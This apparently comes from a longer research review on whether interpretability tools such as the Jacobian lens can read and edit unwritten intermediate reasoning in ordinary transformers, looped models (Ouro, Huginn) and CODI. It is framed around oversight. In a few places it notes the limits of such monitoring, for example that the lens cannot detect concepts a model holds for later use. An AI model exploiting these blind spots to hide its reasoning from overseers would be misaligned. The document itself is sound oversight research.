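- How much of an ordinary forward pass can researchers read, and do interventions confirm what they find?
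- Do the same readouts work between loops, and on vectors that go from the last layer back to the first? Tools that worked on an ordinary model but failed on a comparable recurrent one, even after refitting, would be strong evidence against shared feature directions.
- Do small errors shrink or grow over many steps, especially beyond the number used in training?
- Does training on answers alone replace nameable concepts with others? Answering this would take a capable latent model that learned without written solutions, which Coconut's developers tried and failed to produce.
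- If the features remain familiar, does a much longer stretch of unwritten reasoning still make a model harder to oversee?

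## How much of an ordinary forward pass can be read

An ordinary model can work out an intermediate step and use it without writing it down. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a clear case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have first identified the state as Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

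Individual neurons typically take part in many unrelated computations, so Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's MLPs with an approximation made of 30 million features. Each feature is active on relatively few inputs, and many have a recognisable meaning. They then calculated how strongly the active features promoted one another on this prompt. Features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" by a path that skipped Texas.

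The substitute might have reached the answer differently from the real model, so the researchers also tested the steps on Haiku itself. The results show that the model's representation of Texas is not alien. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a version of the sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

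This example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases the method captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, introduced in Anthropic's J-space paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), corrects a weakness of the logit lens. The logit lens works only if the earlier layer already represents a concept along the direction that the output map reads. The Jacobian lens also doesn't need millions of learned features.

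Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. A middle layer represents "spider" with the first number, a later layer adds the first number to the second, and the output map computes the score for "spider" from the second. A middle state of (3, 0) contains the concept, but the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. A better readout would first account for the later layer, which turns (3, 0) into (3, 3).

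Real layers are more complicated, but their response to a small enough change is close to linear. If the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t changes slightly, the final hidden state shifts at that position and, through attention, at later positions t′. A matrix called the Jacobian records these shifts. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per unit change in one number of the earlier state. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

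J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

They multiply the hidden state they want to read by this matrix, then apply the model's usual normalisation and output map W:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the hidden state. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

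The averaging filters out effects specific to one prompt. In a question about how many legs a spider has, strengthening "spider" makes the answer "8" more likely. Across ordinary text, the more consistent effect is to make the model more likely to say "spider", either immediately or later. Including later positions is also important. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the work, notes that versions restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

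An explainer called *J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses more systematically on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions. The tuned lens did worst. It is trained to predict the final output, so it tends to show the answer early and skip the intermediate steps. On a question with the intermediate concept Mars and the answer "red", it showed "red" from about 38% of the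 way through the layers.

They also found that in early layers the tuned lens outperformed the logit lens only because of a learned constant, which doesn't depend on the hidden state. Sensible-looking predictions from an early layer may therefore reveal nothing about what that layer contains.

### Changing an unwritten step

The Jacobian lens assigns each token a direction in the residual stream, so researchers can use it to edit concepts as well as read them. To swap "spider" for "ant", Gurnee and colleagues measure the hidden state's component along each token's direction, exchange the two values and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

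One test gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping out "spider" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. In another test, the model completed a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the edit affected a word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

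Gurnee and colleagues then tried 50 two-step factual questions, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A swap could succeed merely because the direction for "spider" overlaps with the direction for "8", so that replacing it with "ant" also adds some "6". In that case, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer directly should work at the same layers. But Gurnee and colleagues found that the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

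Nanda found this persuasive and replicated the core claims on Qwen3.6-27B. But on some of the prompts he examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the overlap explanation is harder to dismiss for those prompts.

Arithmetic shows successive steps most clearly. On "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 first about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only near the end. Gurnee and colleagues checked these depths without the lens by averaging hidden states from many prompts with a different intermediate value and adding the difference to the model's state at one layer at a time. Changing the 21 altered the answer when they intervened at around 71% of the depth, and changing the 42 did so at around 79%.

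On Sonnet 4.5, they also substituted the same number at different steps. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 much more likely, because the model only had to add 7. Replacing 21 with 63 instead favoured 133, because the model still had to double the number and add 7. This is good evidence that later layers use each number as an intermediate value, and that the swap does more than push the model towards a particular output.

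However, success varied a lot with what was swapped. In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, while number swaps never succeeded, although swaps of computed numbers had worked in the arithmetic example. Doubling the strength of the edit raised the total number of successes to 101.

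### How much the readable part does

The lens directions account for only a small part of how a model represents a concept. To test whether the rest matters, Gurnee and colleagues built a separate representation of each intermediate concept by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split this into a part that up to 25 lens directions could reconstruct, which they call the J-space component, and a remainder. The J-space component held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance. They then swapped each part separately on 90 two-step questions:

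| What they swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The tokens' lens directions | 60% |
| Only the J-space component | 61% |
| Only the remainder | 28% |
| Only the remainder, with the J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder affects these answers mostly by changing the readable part at a later layer. For this kind of reasoning, the answer depends mostly on the small part that the lens can read.

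Suppressing that part gives a similar result. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a range of layers, excluding those for tokens the model was already likely to output next. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell nearly to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Performance on summarisation, translation and analogies fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

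Gurnee and colleagues also tested grade-school mathematics, where the model held up much better when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. They think the written steps replaced values the model would otherwise have kept in its hidden states. This is encouraging for the argument, because latent models are supposed to extend unwritten multi-step reasoning, and in ordinary models that reasoning seems to depend heavily on representations people can read.

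But models can use information by routes the lens does not show. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked to name an author who wrote in that language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model could also break lines at about the right width while the lens showed no character counts. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared in the readout, and editing them changed the answer.

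Even the arithmetic example was only partly readable. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition apparently happened outside the J-space, and only its result, 21, became readable. More generally, Nanda says researchers can use the lens to find the variables a model stores but learn little from it about how the model computes them.

### What remains unread

The lens's readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack concepts that a model could put into words or the lens fails to find them. In the last few layers, the readout mainly shows the next token. The useful range on Sonnet 4.5 runs from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, and even there some readouts make no sense.

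The lens also covers only single-token concepts, so "blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens, which learns a direction for each word from hidden states recorded just before the model would say it. With a vocabulary of about 12,700 common words, it recovered longer words about as reliably as short ones. Swapping the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. However, the template lens sometimes showed the final answer instead of an intermediate step, as the tuned lens does, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

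A larger vocabulary would not show how concepts fit together. For example, a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. This matters for oversight because the same words could describe a plan to deceive a user or a plan to stop someone else from deceiving the user.

Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 lens directions are meaningfully active at once in the middle layers. Together they explain at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states beyond what random directions would explain. *J-Space* cautions that this is not the same as 10% of the information or dimensions. The figure also doesn't measure how much of a computation is readable, since a small component can have a large effect, as the swaps showed.

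Tracing influence through the model measures more directly how much of the computation can be read. Gurnee and colleagues diagrammed the arithmetic computation with lens directions as its parts. The readable steps were real and important, but most of the influence on the output passed through the remainder that the lens directions did not capture.

Some of the remainder can be read with other tools. A linear probe could still distinguish past from present tense after Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space component. They also compared the lens with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break hidden states into many features. At most about 15% of its features lined up with the J-space, after they excluded those that simply promote the next token. Many of the others tracked familiar things, such as section headings or the first digit of a page range in a citation. However, these labels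 come from the text on which each feature is active, and most have not been tested by intervention. The remainder is therefore not entirely alien, but nobody has shown that all of it corresponds to human concepts.

### Depth in place of recurrence

The J-space paper is inspired by a theory of the brain in which recurrent connections keep information available over time. A standard transformer has no such connections within a forward pass. Gurnee and colleagues use the unrolling argument to reply that its layers can serve the same function, up to the depth of the network. Beyond that depth, an ordinary model has to write tokens and read them back.

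The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache give recurrence more weight. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call its absence a key difference between transformers and brains, since loops between brain regions sustain activity on their own, while a transformer only reacts to its input. They allow that the difference may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. Successive layers carry out steps in order, as in the arithmetic example, so depth could mimic activity unfolding over time. Writing tokens and reading them back also forms a loop.

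Both accounts support the idea that a few loops and a few extra layers can do similar work, but they provide no evidence about a state that keeps passing through the same layers without becoming text. The experiments used ordinary Claude models. Wang and Reid later applied the Jacobian lens to Ouro and Huginn.

### The standard for latent reasoning

The argument doesn't require a latent model to be fully readable, because ordinary models aren't fully readable. Researchers should be able to find some of the latent model's intermediate concepts. Editing those concepts should change its answers about as often as it does in an ordinary model, and suppressing them should disrupt its multi-step reasoning. Researchers should also expect much of the computation to remain unread, which would count against the argument only if the unread part were larger or harder to read than in a comparable ordinary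 model.

The comparison has to account for model size. Swaps worked less often on Haiku 4.5 than on the larger Claude models, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the readable part changes with scale. The open looped models have only a few billion parameters, so comparing a 40% success rate on one of them with the 70% on Sonnet would show little. A 60% rate on an ordinary model of the same size, tested on the same questions, would be a much more informative comparison.

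## Whether the same tools read looped models

Wang and Reid ran the most direct test so far. They repeated Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens experiments on two looped models, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn (with 16 loops), and on an ordinary transformer, Qwen3.6-27B, for comparison. They could read and edit concepts in all three, but in the looped models they had to fit extra lenses, and their edits worked only at certain loops.

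### Fitting a lens to each loop

Interpretability software usually assumes that each layer runs once per forward pass. On a looped model, a standard recorder overwrites each loop with the next, without warning, and keeps only the last. Wang and Reid wrote an adapter that treats every layer application as a separate layer, so layer 10 in Ouro's third loop becomes layer 106 of a 192-layer stack. The adapter applies the unrolling argument in practice and lets existing lens code run unchanged. Other tools carry over in the same way. In *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) unroll the loop to work out which loops a given training example influenced.

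Wang and Reid first fitted the lens to the final layer, as researchers do with ordinary models. In Ouro's first three loops, this lens returned mostly punctuation. They then fitted a separate lens for the end of each loop, and the concepts appeared. With only the first lens, a researcher might have concluded that three quarters of Ouro's computation was unreadable.

The first lens failed partly because of distance from the target. Close to the target, the linear effect that the lens averages is similar from prompt to prompt, but further away it varies so much that the average shrinks towards zero. The same thing happens in Qwen, where the averaged effect at 39 layers from the target predicts the actual next token only 2% of the time. A few concept directions still survive the averaging in Qwen, but in Ouro they don't seem to survive a loop boundary.

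### The boot-shaped country in Ouro

One of Wang and Reid's prompts was "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the middle layers of Ouro's first loop, the lens shows only words like "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". In the second loop it shows "Italy", which is not in the prompt, and "Italy" remains readable in the middle layers of loops 3 and 4.

The number of loops Ouro needs seems to depend on the question. For the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" ranks first at the end of loop 1. For 47 + 38, the state at the end of loop 2 shows "eighty", but the full answer doesn't stabilize in the middle layers until loop 4.

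Wang and Reid then tested whether "Italy" carries over from one loop to the next. They took the hidden state in the middle of loop 2, applied the average linear effect of all the layers up to the middle of loop 3, and looked for "Italy" in the result. The concept was present in the real states at both ends, but in the calculated state the component along "Italy" was about a tenth of its real value in loop 3 and no stronger than for control concepts. Distance alone doesn't explain the loss, because in Qwen the calculation preserved "Italy" across 39 layers, even though the calculated state resembled the real one less closely than in Ouro.

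Their explanation is that Ouro translates its results at the end of every loop. Zhu and colleagues trained the output map to decode the state at these points, which pushes the state into a form close to tokens. The next loop encodes it again. The state does look unusually readable at the ends of loops. At the end of loop 3, the output map already gives Ouro's final token 92% of the time, compared with only 71% one layer before the end of loop 4, much later in the computation.

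The boundary test follows one concept through one riddle, so it needs repeating on more prompts. If the result holds up, looping the whole stack adds a translation step every 48 layers, which a plain stack doesn't have. This step doesn't make the content alien, since "Italy" is readable on both sides of it.

Experiments on much smaller models suggest that this translation can go wrong. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a two-loop transformer on invented facts of the form "Alice's son is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Carol", then asked it for the wife of Alice's son. After the first loop, the output map gave "Bob" a probability of almost 1, but the hidden state had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the embedding of "Bob", where 1 would mean the same direction. The model answered only 8.3% of questions correctly about people whose facts it had never had to combine in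 training. When Fu and colleagues mixed the embedding of "Bob" into the state between loops, in roughly equal parts, accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

A researcher could therefore read the intermediate step even when the model's next loop could not use it. This supports the objection that early layers may struggle with vectors from the top of the stack, but that objection is more about performance than readability.

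A readable prediction at the end of each loop also doesn't guarantee that the whole state is readable. In *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, Sharma and Vu (2026) trained small looped models to predict the next token after every loop, and the norm of the hidden state still grew into the tens of thousands. The models normalised the state before decoding it, so the training loss did not depend on its norm. Ouro avoids this problem by normalising between loops, but the lesson probably applies more widely, because training the output map to read a state puts little direct pressure on anything the map ignores.

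### Huginn recomputes its answer from the input

Huginn has no translation step between its loops. Wang and Reid found that each lens worked only in the one or two loops before its target. When the prompt asked for the capital of the country known for sushi, a lens aimed at the end of loop 4 ranked "Tokyo" first in loops 2 and 3. A lens aimed at loop 8 did so in loop 7, one aimed at loop 12 in loops 10 and 11, and one aimed at the output in loops 14 and 15.

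When Wang and Reid fitted a lens for the end of every loop, the amount of readable content in Huginn stayed roughly level through the middle of the computation and jumped only in the closing layers. With only four lenses, it had seemed to build up from loop to loop because the later loops happened to lie closer to a lens's target. This is a good reason to be suspicious of any chart that shows latent reasoning becoming clearer with depth.

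"Tokyo" therefore stays readable from about loop 2 to the end. The state may store it, as the residual stream of an ordinary model would, or Huginn may recompute it at every loop from the injected input. Wang and Reid tested these explanations in two ways.

In the first test they weakened the injected input from some loop onwards. If the state stored the answer, weakening the input late should do little harm. But when they reduced it to a quarter of its strength or less, the model did not recover the original next token on any of the eight prompts, even when they did this only for the last four loops. When they removed the input entirely from loop 8, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. Keeping the input at three quarters of its strength did almost no harm.

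Huginn's core never ran without its input during training, so cutting the input in that test may have broken the computation in general rather than exposed a lack of memory. The second test avoids this problem by swapping in the encoded input of another prompt that differed by one word. In all 30 runs, Huginn gave the answer to the new prompt, even when the swap came as late as loop 12. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one reached nearly the top rank within about four.

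So Huginn's state retains information for roughly two loops, and anything that lasts longer depends on the input being fed in again. An ordinary deep pass differs because nothing re-supplies the encoded prompt halfway up the stack. If anything, this difference seems reassuring for oversight, because a state that keeps returning to what the prompt implies has less room for a long chain of hidden reasoning. But Huginn is one small model, and a model trained on harder problems might learn to retain more.

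### Extra depth and a repeated program

A looped model can be described as a deeper network or as one program that runs several times. Wang and Reid's lenses support both descriptions, depending on what one measures.

Each lens contains a matrix for every layer application, which records how a change there affects the lens's target. When the target is the final output, layer 10 in Ouro's second loop is 96 layers further from it than layer 10 in the fourth loop. These matrices show no visible sign that the loops share weights. Matrices for the same layer in different loops have an average similarity of 0.676, slightly below the 0.711 average for all pairs of layers. A layer application's effect on the final answer depends on its place in the whole computation, which agrees with the argument.

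If we instead measure each one's effect on the end of its own loop, the two are equally far from their targets. The similarity in Ouro is then 0.885, compared with 0.716 for layers at mismatched distances. In Huginn, lenses aimed at the ends of loops 8 and 12 have a similarity of 0.9991, so they are interchangeable. Shifting one of them by a single loop reduces the similarity to 0.43.

This supports the claim that feature directions stay the same. The lens finds the direction for "Italy" by running the output map's direction for that word backwards through the lens matrix, so nearly identical matrices give nearly identical directions. The evidence is very strong for Huginn and fairly strong for Ouro, where an average similarity of 0.885 leaves room for some concepts' directions to change. A researcher can also save work by fitting a lens for one of Huginn's loops and reusing it in the others,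 which isn't possible across the distinct layers of an ordinary model.

Linear probes give similar results. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained probes on a version of Ouro to pick the best of several candidate answers. A probe trained on loop 4 worked on loop 1 about as well as one trained on loop 1, but probes trained on loop 1 lost between 0.11 and 0.21 in accuracy on loop 4. Kirin attributes this loss to loop 1 containing the same signal more faintly, which makes its direction hard to estimate from loop 1 alone. However, steering Ouro along probe directions did not improve its answers, so no intervention has confirmed what the probes detect.

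Attention heads, the units within each attention layer that determine which positions the model draws information from, also seem fairly stable across loops. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* compares what each head attends to from loop to loop in eight models from four families. On a scale where 0 means that a head behaves identically in every loop and 1 means that it differs from itself as much as from other heads, the models scored between 0.02 and 0.44. The comparison covers only the last layer of each looped block, but it includes far more models than Wang and Reid's.

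### Editing concepts between loops

Readouts need confirmation from interventions, and the looped models differ more from Qwen and from each other under interventions than in readouts. Wang and Reid reran Gurnee and colleagues' swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers. They also swapped the intermediate concept in two-step questions and removed the ten lens directions that best accounted for each hidden state.

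| Result | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed as predicted, 192 swaps | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Answer changed as predicted, 90 two-step questions | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Correct on the same two-step questions with no edit | 63% | 48% | 28% |
| Correct answers that survived removal of ten lens directions | 64% | 0% | 4% |
| Correct answers that survived removal of ten random-token directions | 97% | 88% | 93% |

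Ouro's 38% is impressive for a model with a tenth of Qwen's parameters, especially since swaps worked least often in the smallest Claude model. The concepts that Wang and Reid managed to swap are clearly not alien under our definition. Huginn does much worse, but only partly because it often can't answer the questions in the first place. Its swap rate on the two-step questions is about a fifth of its unedited accuracy, compared with about three fifths for Ouro and four fifths for Qwen.

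The removal test suggests the opposite. Both looped models depended almost completely on the readable directions, while Qwen kept 64% of its correct answers without them. Wang and Reid edited about twice as many layer applications in Ouro as in Qwen, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the random-token control suggests that the amount removed doesn't fully explain the damage. Up to 50 lens directions also explained more of the hidden state's variance in the looped models, with 21.5% in Ouro and 10.2% in Huginn, against 4.3% in Qwen. At least by this crude measure, the unread remainder doesn't seem to be larger in looped models.

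The 38% for Ouro comes from maintaining the swap in loops 2, 3 and 4. Editing loop 2 alone worked in only 21% of trials, loop 3 alone in 29% and loop 4 alone in 25%. Wang and Reid tracked the ranks of both answers to see why single-loop edits failed. When a swap in loop 2 failed, the new answer typically reached rank 7 at the end of that loop, but fell to rank 44 by loop 4 as the later loops recomputed the original answer and returned it to first place. When a swap in loop 4 failed, the original was already in first place and the edit was too weak to displace it.

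For the same reason, removing a single concept's direction in loop 2 changed none of Ouro's 42 correct answers. Removing ten directions there left only 6 of the 42 unchanged, so the next loop can apparently undo a small edit but not a large one. If an intervention meant to test a readout on a looped model has no effect, the readout may be wrong, or a later loop may have undone the edit.

In Huginn, only swaps near the output mattered. A swap in the last few loops gave exactly the same results as swaps in three separate stretches of loops, and a swap in the stretch just before the last few loops worked only 3% of the time.

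Doubling the strength of the edits raised the success rate in Claude but cut it from 38% to 7% in Ouro and from 13% to 1% in Huginn, the two looped models. Wang and Reid don't establish why, though the drop suggests that these models tolerate a narrower range of edits. Number swaps never worked on either looped model, but they never worked on Claude in this test either.

### Concepts the models would not name

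Huginn scored high on one of two further, similar-looking tests and low on the other. In the first, Wang and Reid replaced a concept that the model had already computed and was about to output. The replacement appeared among Huginn's top five next tokens in 124 of 126 trials (98%), compared with 80% for Ouro and 69% for Qwen. The lens directions therefore affect Huginn's output, but a concept the model is about to output is among the easiest to edit, so the test provides little evidence about intermediate steps.

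In the other test, they added a concept unrelated to the prompt and asked the model what it was thinking of. None of the 97 concepts they added to Huginn reached the top 100 tokens at any strength. In Ouro, the added concept was the top token 31% of the time. For example, adding "lightning" at the highest strength raised the word from rank 7,524 to rank 8 in Ouro, but only from 15,969 to 3,151 in Huginn.

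Qwen also failed, with a best rank of 173, so Huginn's score is weak evidence that recurrence makes concepts inaccessible. Wang and Reid think Ouro succeeded because its training decodes the state after every loop. That is plausible, but Ouro is the only one of the three models trained this way, and it differs from the others in many other respects.

A third kind of failure affected all three models equally. When Wang and Reid asked a model to bring something to mind without using it, the lens showed nothing. The lens measures how a state affects the model's output, so it can't distinguish an absent concept from one the model holds but isn't using. This is a serious limitation for detecting plans that a model has set aside for later. Because the limitation applies equally to ordinary and looped models, it doesn't count against the argument, but it does make the argument less reassuring.

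### The search for a chain of steps in Huginn

A year earlier, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had examined Huginn's internals in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* and found much less encouraging results. They gave it arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to answer immediately. If Huginn reasons step by step in its loops, the intermediate result, 6, should become prominent before the answer, 7.

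They used two readouts, the logit lens and what they call the coda lens, which runs a hidden state through Huginn's two closing layers before applying the output map. The results were very different. For the state after the fourth and last layer of the looped core, the logit lens gave words like "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first core layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, while the coda lens gave words like "answer" and "clarification".

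Lu and colleagues then used each readout at the layers where it worked best to track 67 sums that Huginn had answered correctly. The intermediate result and the final answer rose in rank together over the first few loops, with the final answer ahead on average. In most examples the two swapped ranks at around loop 6, which might mean that Huginn was re-evaluating its answer, but Lu and colleagues left this for future work. They concluded that there was little evidence of a readable latent chain of thought, though their tools might have missed a subtler one.

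Some of the gap between the two papers surely comes from the choice of lens. Lu and colleagues' results show that the wrong readout can turn digits into nonsense, and the Jacobian lens often shows clearly what the logit lens shows only faintly. At one point where Huginn was describing a stadium, the logit lens gave "excitement" a probability of 0.06 and the Jacobian lens gave it 0.88. The papers also disagree about the logit lens itself. Wang and Reid found it most confident after the last core layer of each loop, where Lu and colleagues found it useless. This may be because they used different prompts, but neither paper resolves the disagreement.

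I don't think the lens explains most of the gap, though, because the papers were looking for different things.

Most of the content that Wang and Reid followed through Huginn's loops was the answer, like "Tokyo", rather than an intermediate step, like "Japan". One exception was "French", which was readable by loop 3 when the prompt asked about the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower. But on a version of the boot riddle, "Italy" and related words hardly appeared in Huginn, and it wrongly answered that the currency before 2002 was the euro. In Ouro, which answered correctly, "Italy" grew stronger from loop to loop while "euro" faded after the second. Huginn can therefore have readable content throughout its loops and still show little sign of a readable chain of steps.

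Huginn may also not be doing much latent reasoning. It got only 19% of Lu and colleagues' sums right. On GSM8K without written reasoning, extra loops raised its score from 3.1% to at most 4.9%. When it wrote out the steps, it scored 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under lenient marking. A model that mostly recomputes one answer from its input would give much the same results. According to *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026), Huginn changed its answer to 61 of 128 multiple-choice questions between the fourth loop and the last, but 30 of those changes were from one wrong answer to another.

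In many looped models, later loops rarely change the next token. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* reports that six of its eight models had settled 76 to 89% of their answer tokens after the first loop. Huginn had settled only 33% by then and took 8 to 11 loops to reach 90%.

A model may still have taken intermediate steps that don't appear in the readout. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, studied a tiny looped model that could follow up to ten linked facts. The model needed more loops for longer chains, but the intermediate facts never appeared through the output map. In Fu and colleagues' model, they could be read almost perfectly, so how a model is trained seems to affect whether its steps are readable.

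The obvious next experiment is to use the Jacobian lens on Huginn as it works through Lu and colleagues' 67 sums, and then edit the intermediate results. An ordinary model of the same size should go through the same test, because small ordinary models may not show a clear sequence of steps either.

### Steering the state that enters a loop

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows that loops with the same weights can take different steps, so understanding one loop may not be enough to understand them all. Wu and colleagues trained small looped models on graphs in which each node has an arrow to exactly one other node. Given a starting node, the model had to name the node eight arrows further on. When they decoded the state after each loop, they found that some runs had advanced about one node per loop and others about two, even within the same model.

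They then froze a model and inserted a learned linear map, M, just before one extra loop, so that the model computed F(M(h)) instead of F(h), where h is the state and F is the looped block. The map changed each position separately, so it could not look up arrows in the graph, and F still had to do that. Without a map, the extra loop advanced one node 48.2% of the time. One map raised this to 99.6% on graphs that were new to the model. Another made the same loop advance two nodes 98.2% of the time.

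The maps worked largely by changing where the model attended. Wu and colleagues patched the attention pattern from a two-node run into a one-node run, without changing the values that attention copies. This raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%.

They found the same mechanism in Ouro-2.6B after lightly fine-tuning it to track a letter passed from person to person. When asked to follow eight transfers, twice as many as in the fine-tuning, Ouro scored 0 out of 256 alone and 251 with a learned map. It scored 248 when they patched in only the attention patterns of 16 heads in the last loop.

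These results fit Wang and Reid's repeated program if we think of a loop as a function called several times with different arguments. The code stays the same, but what it does depends on the arguments. A head can also behave in the same general way on each pass, as the comparison of eight models found, while retrieving a different fact each time.

This is mostly encouraging for the argument. Activation patching worked between loops much as it does between layers, and a simple linear change to the state could control what came next. But Wu and colleagues trained their maps to produce a chosen result, rather than finding a "move two nodes" concept in the state and editing it. The experiment therefore shows that the state can be controlled, but not that people can interpret it.

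The control also had limits. Models that had learned to advance one node per loop could be steered into advancing two only 13.2% of the time, which suggests that the maps select among skills the models already have. The maps also became less reliable with repeated use. Applying the one-node map three times in a row reached the right node 56.3% of the time, and accuracy for mixed sequences of maps fell to 10.1% by the eighth loop.

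### Two small models that differ in many ways

Nearly all the detailed evidence here comes from two models, Ouro (2.6 billion parameters) and Huginn (3.5 billion). They differ in which layers they loop, whether they re-inject the input, and their training, including the data. Wang and Reid find that content crosses loop boundaries in Huginn but not in Ouro. Any of these differences could be responsible, and Wang and Reid acknowledge that they can't isolate the cause using released models. They got similar results from a version of Ouro with extra training on reasoning, but it is still the same underlying model.

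The comparison with Qwen has a similar problem, because Qwen is about ten times as large as Ouro and has had different training.

Researchers could settle some of this by fitting Jacobian lenses to looped models that differ in one design choice at a time, to see which of the differences between Ouro and Huginn affect what they can read. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, have already trained such models with 730 million parameters, varying choices such as where the loop sits and whether the input is fed in again at every step (input injection). They measured only performance, and found, for instance, that input injection generally helped with tasks that depend on details in the prompt but sometimes hurt mathematics.

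## Whether fed-back hidden states carry readable steps

Coconut and CODI feed a last-layer vector into the first layer at the next position, which makes them a harder test than looped models of whether feature directions stay the same. Researchers have still found recognizable numbers in these vectors, though they disagree more about whether the models use those numbers.

### Two stored numbers in CODI

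*Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, December 2025) examined a one-billion-parameter CODI model that produces six continuous thoughts before it answers. The researchers made 1,000 three-step word problems by filling 20 templates with small numbers. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then every member recruits 2 more people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24.

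The logit lens showed 8 at the third thought and 16 at the fifth. Most other readouts had low probabilities and made little sense. The final answer, 24, did not appear in any thought. Cywinski and colleagues attribute this to the written solutions in the training data, which left out the last step.

To test whether the model used these numbers, they replaced the third or fifth thought with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy did not change when the other problems had the same intermediate value, but it fell notably when the value was different. Neither replacement made a difference at the remaining positions.

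They also checked whether the answer changed as predicted. For example, if the fifth thought holds 20 instead of 16, the model should answer 28. It gave the predicted answer much more often than it did with a random vector in that position, but still not very often. One reason may be that the question was still in the model's input, and its numbers still gave 24.

A further experiment removed this competition. Cywinski and colleagues averaged the hidden states of each question over 50 versions with different numbers, which kept the problem's structure but obscured the specific numbers. The model almost never answered these averaged questions correctly. When they restored its original thoughts, accuracy rose to about 20%, compared with 55% on intact questions. Thoughts averaged from other problems with the same two intermediate values worked equally well, but thoughts with different values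 did not help.

The third and fifth thoughts are not alien, because the logit lens matches them to numbers and the interventions confirm the match. But the gap between 20% and 55% suggests that the model also gets a lot of information directly from the question.

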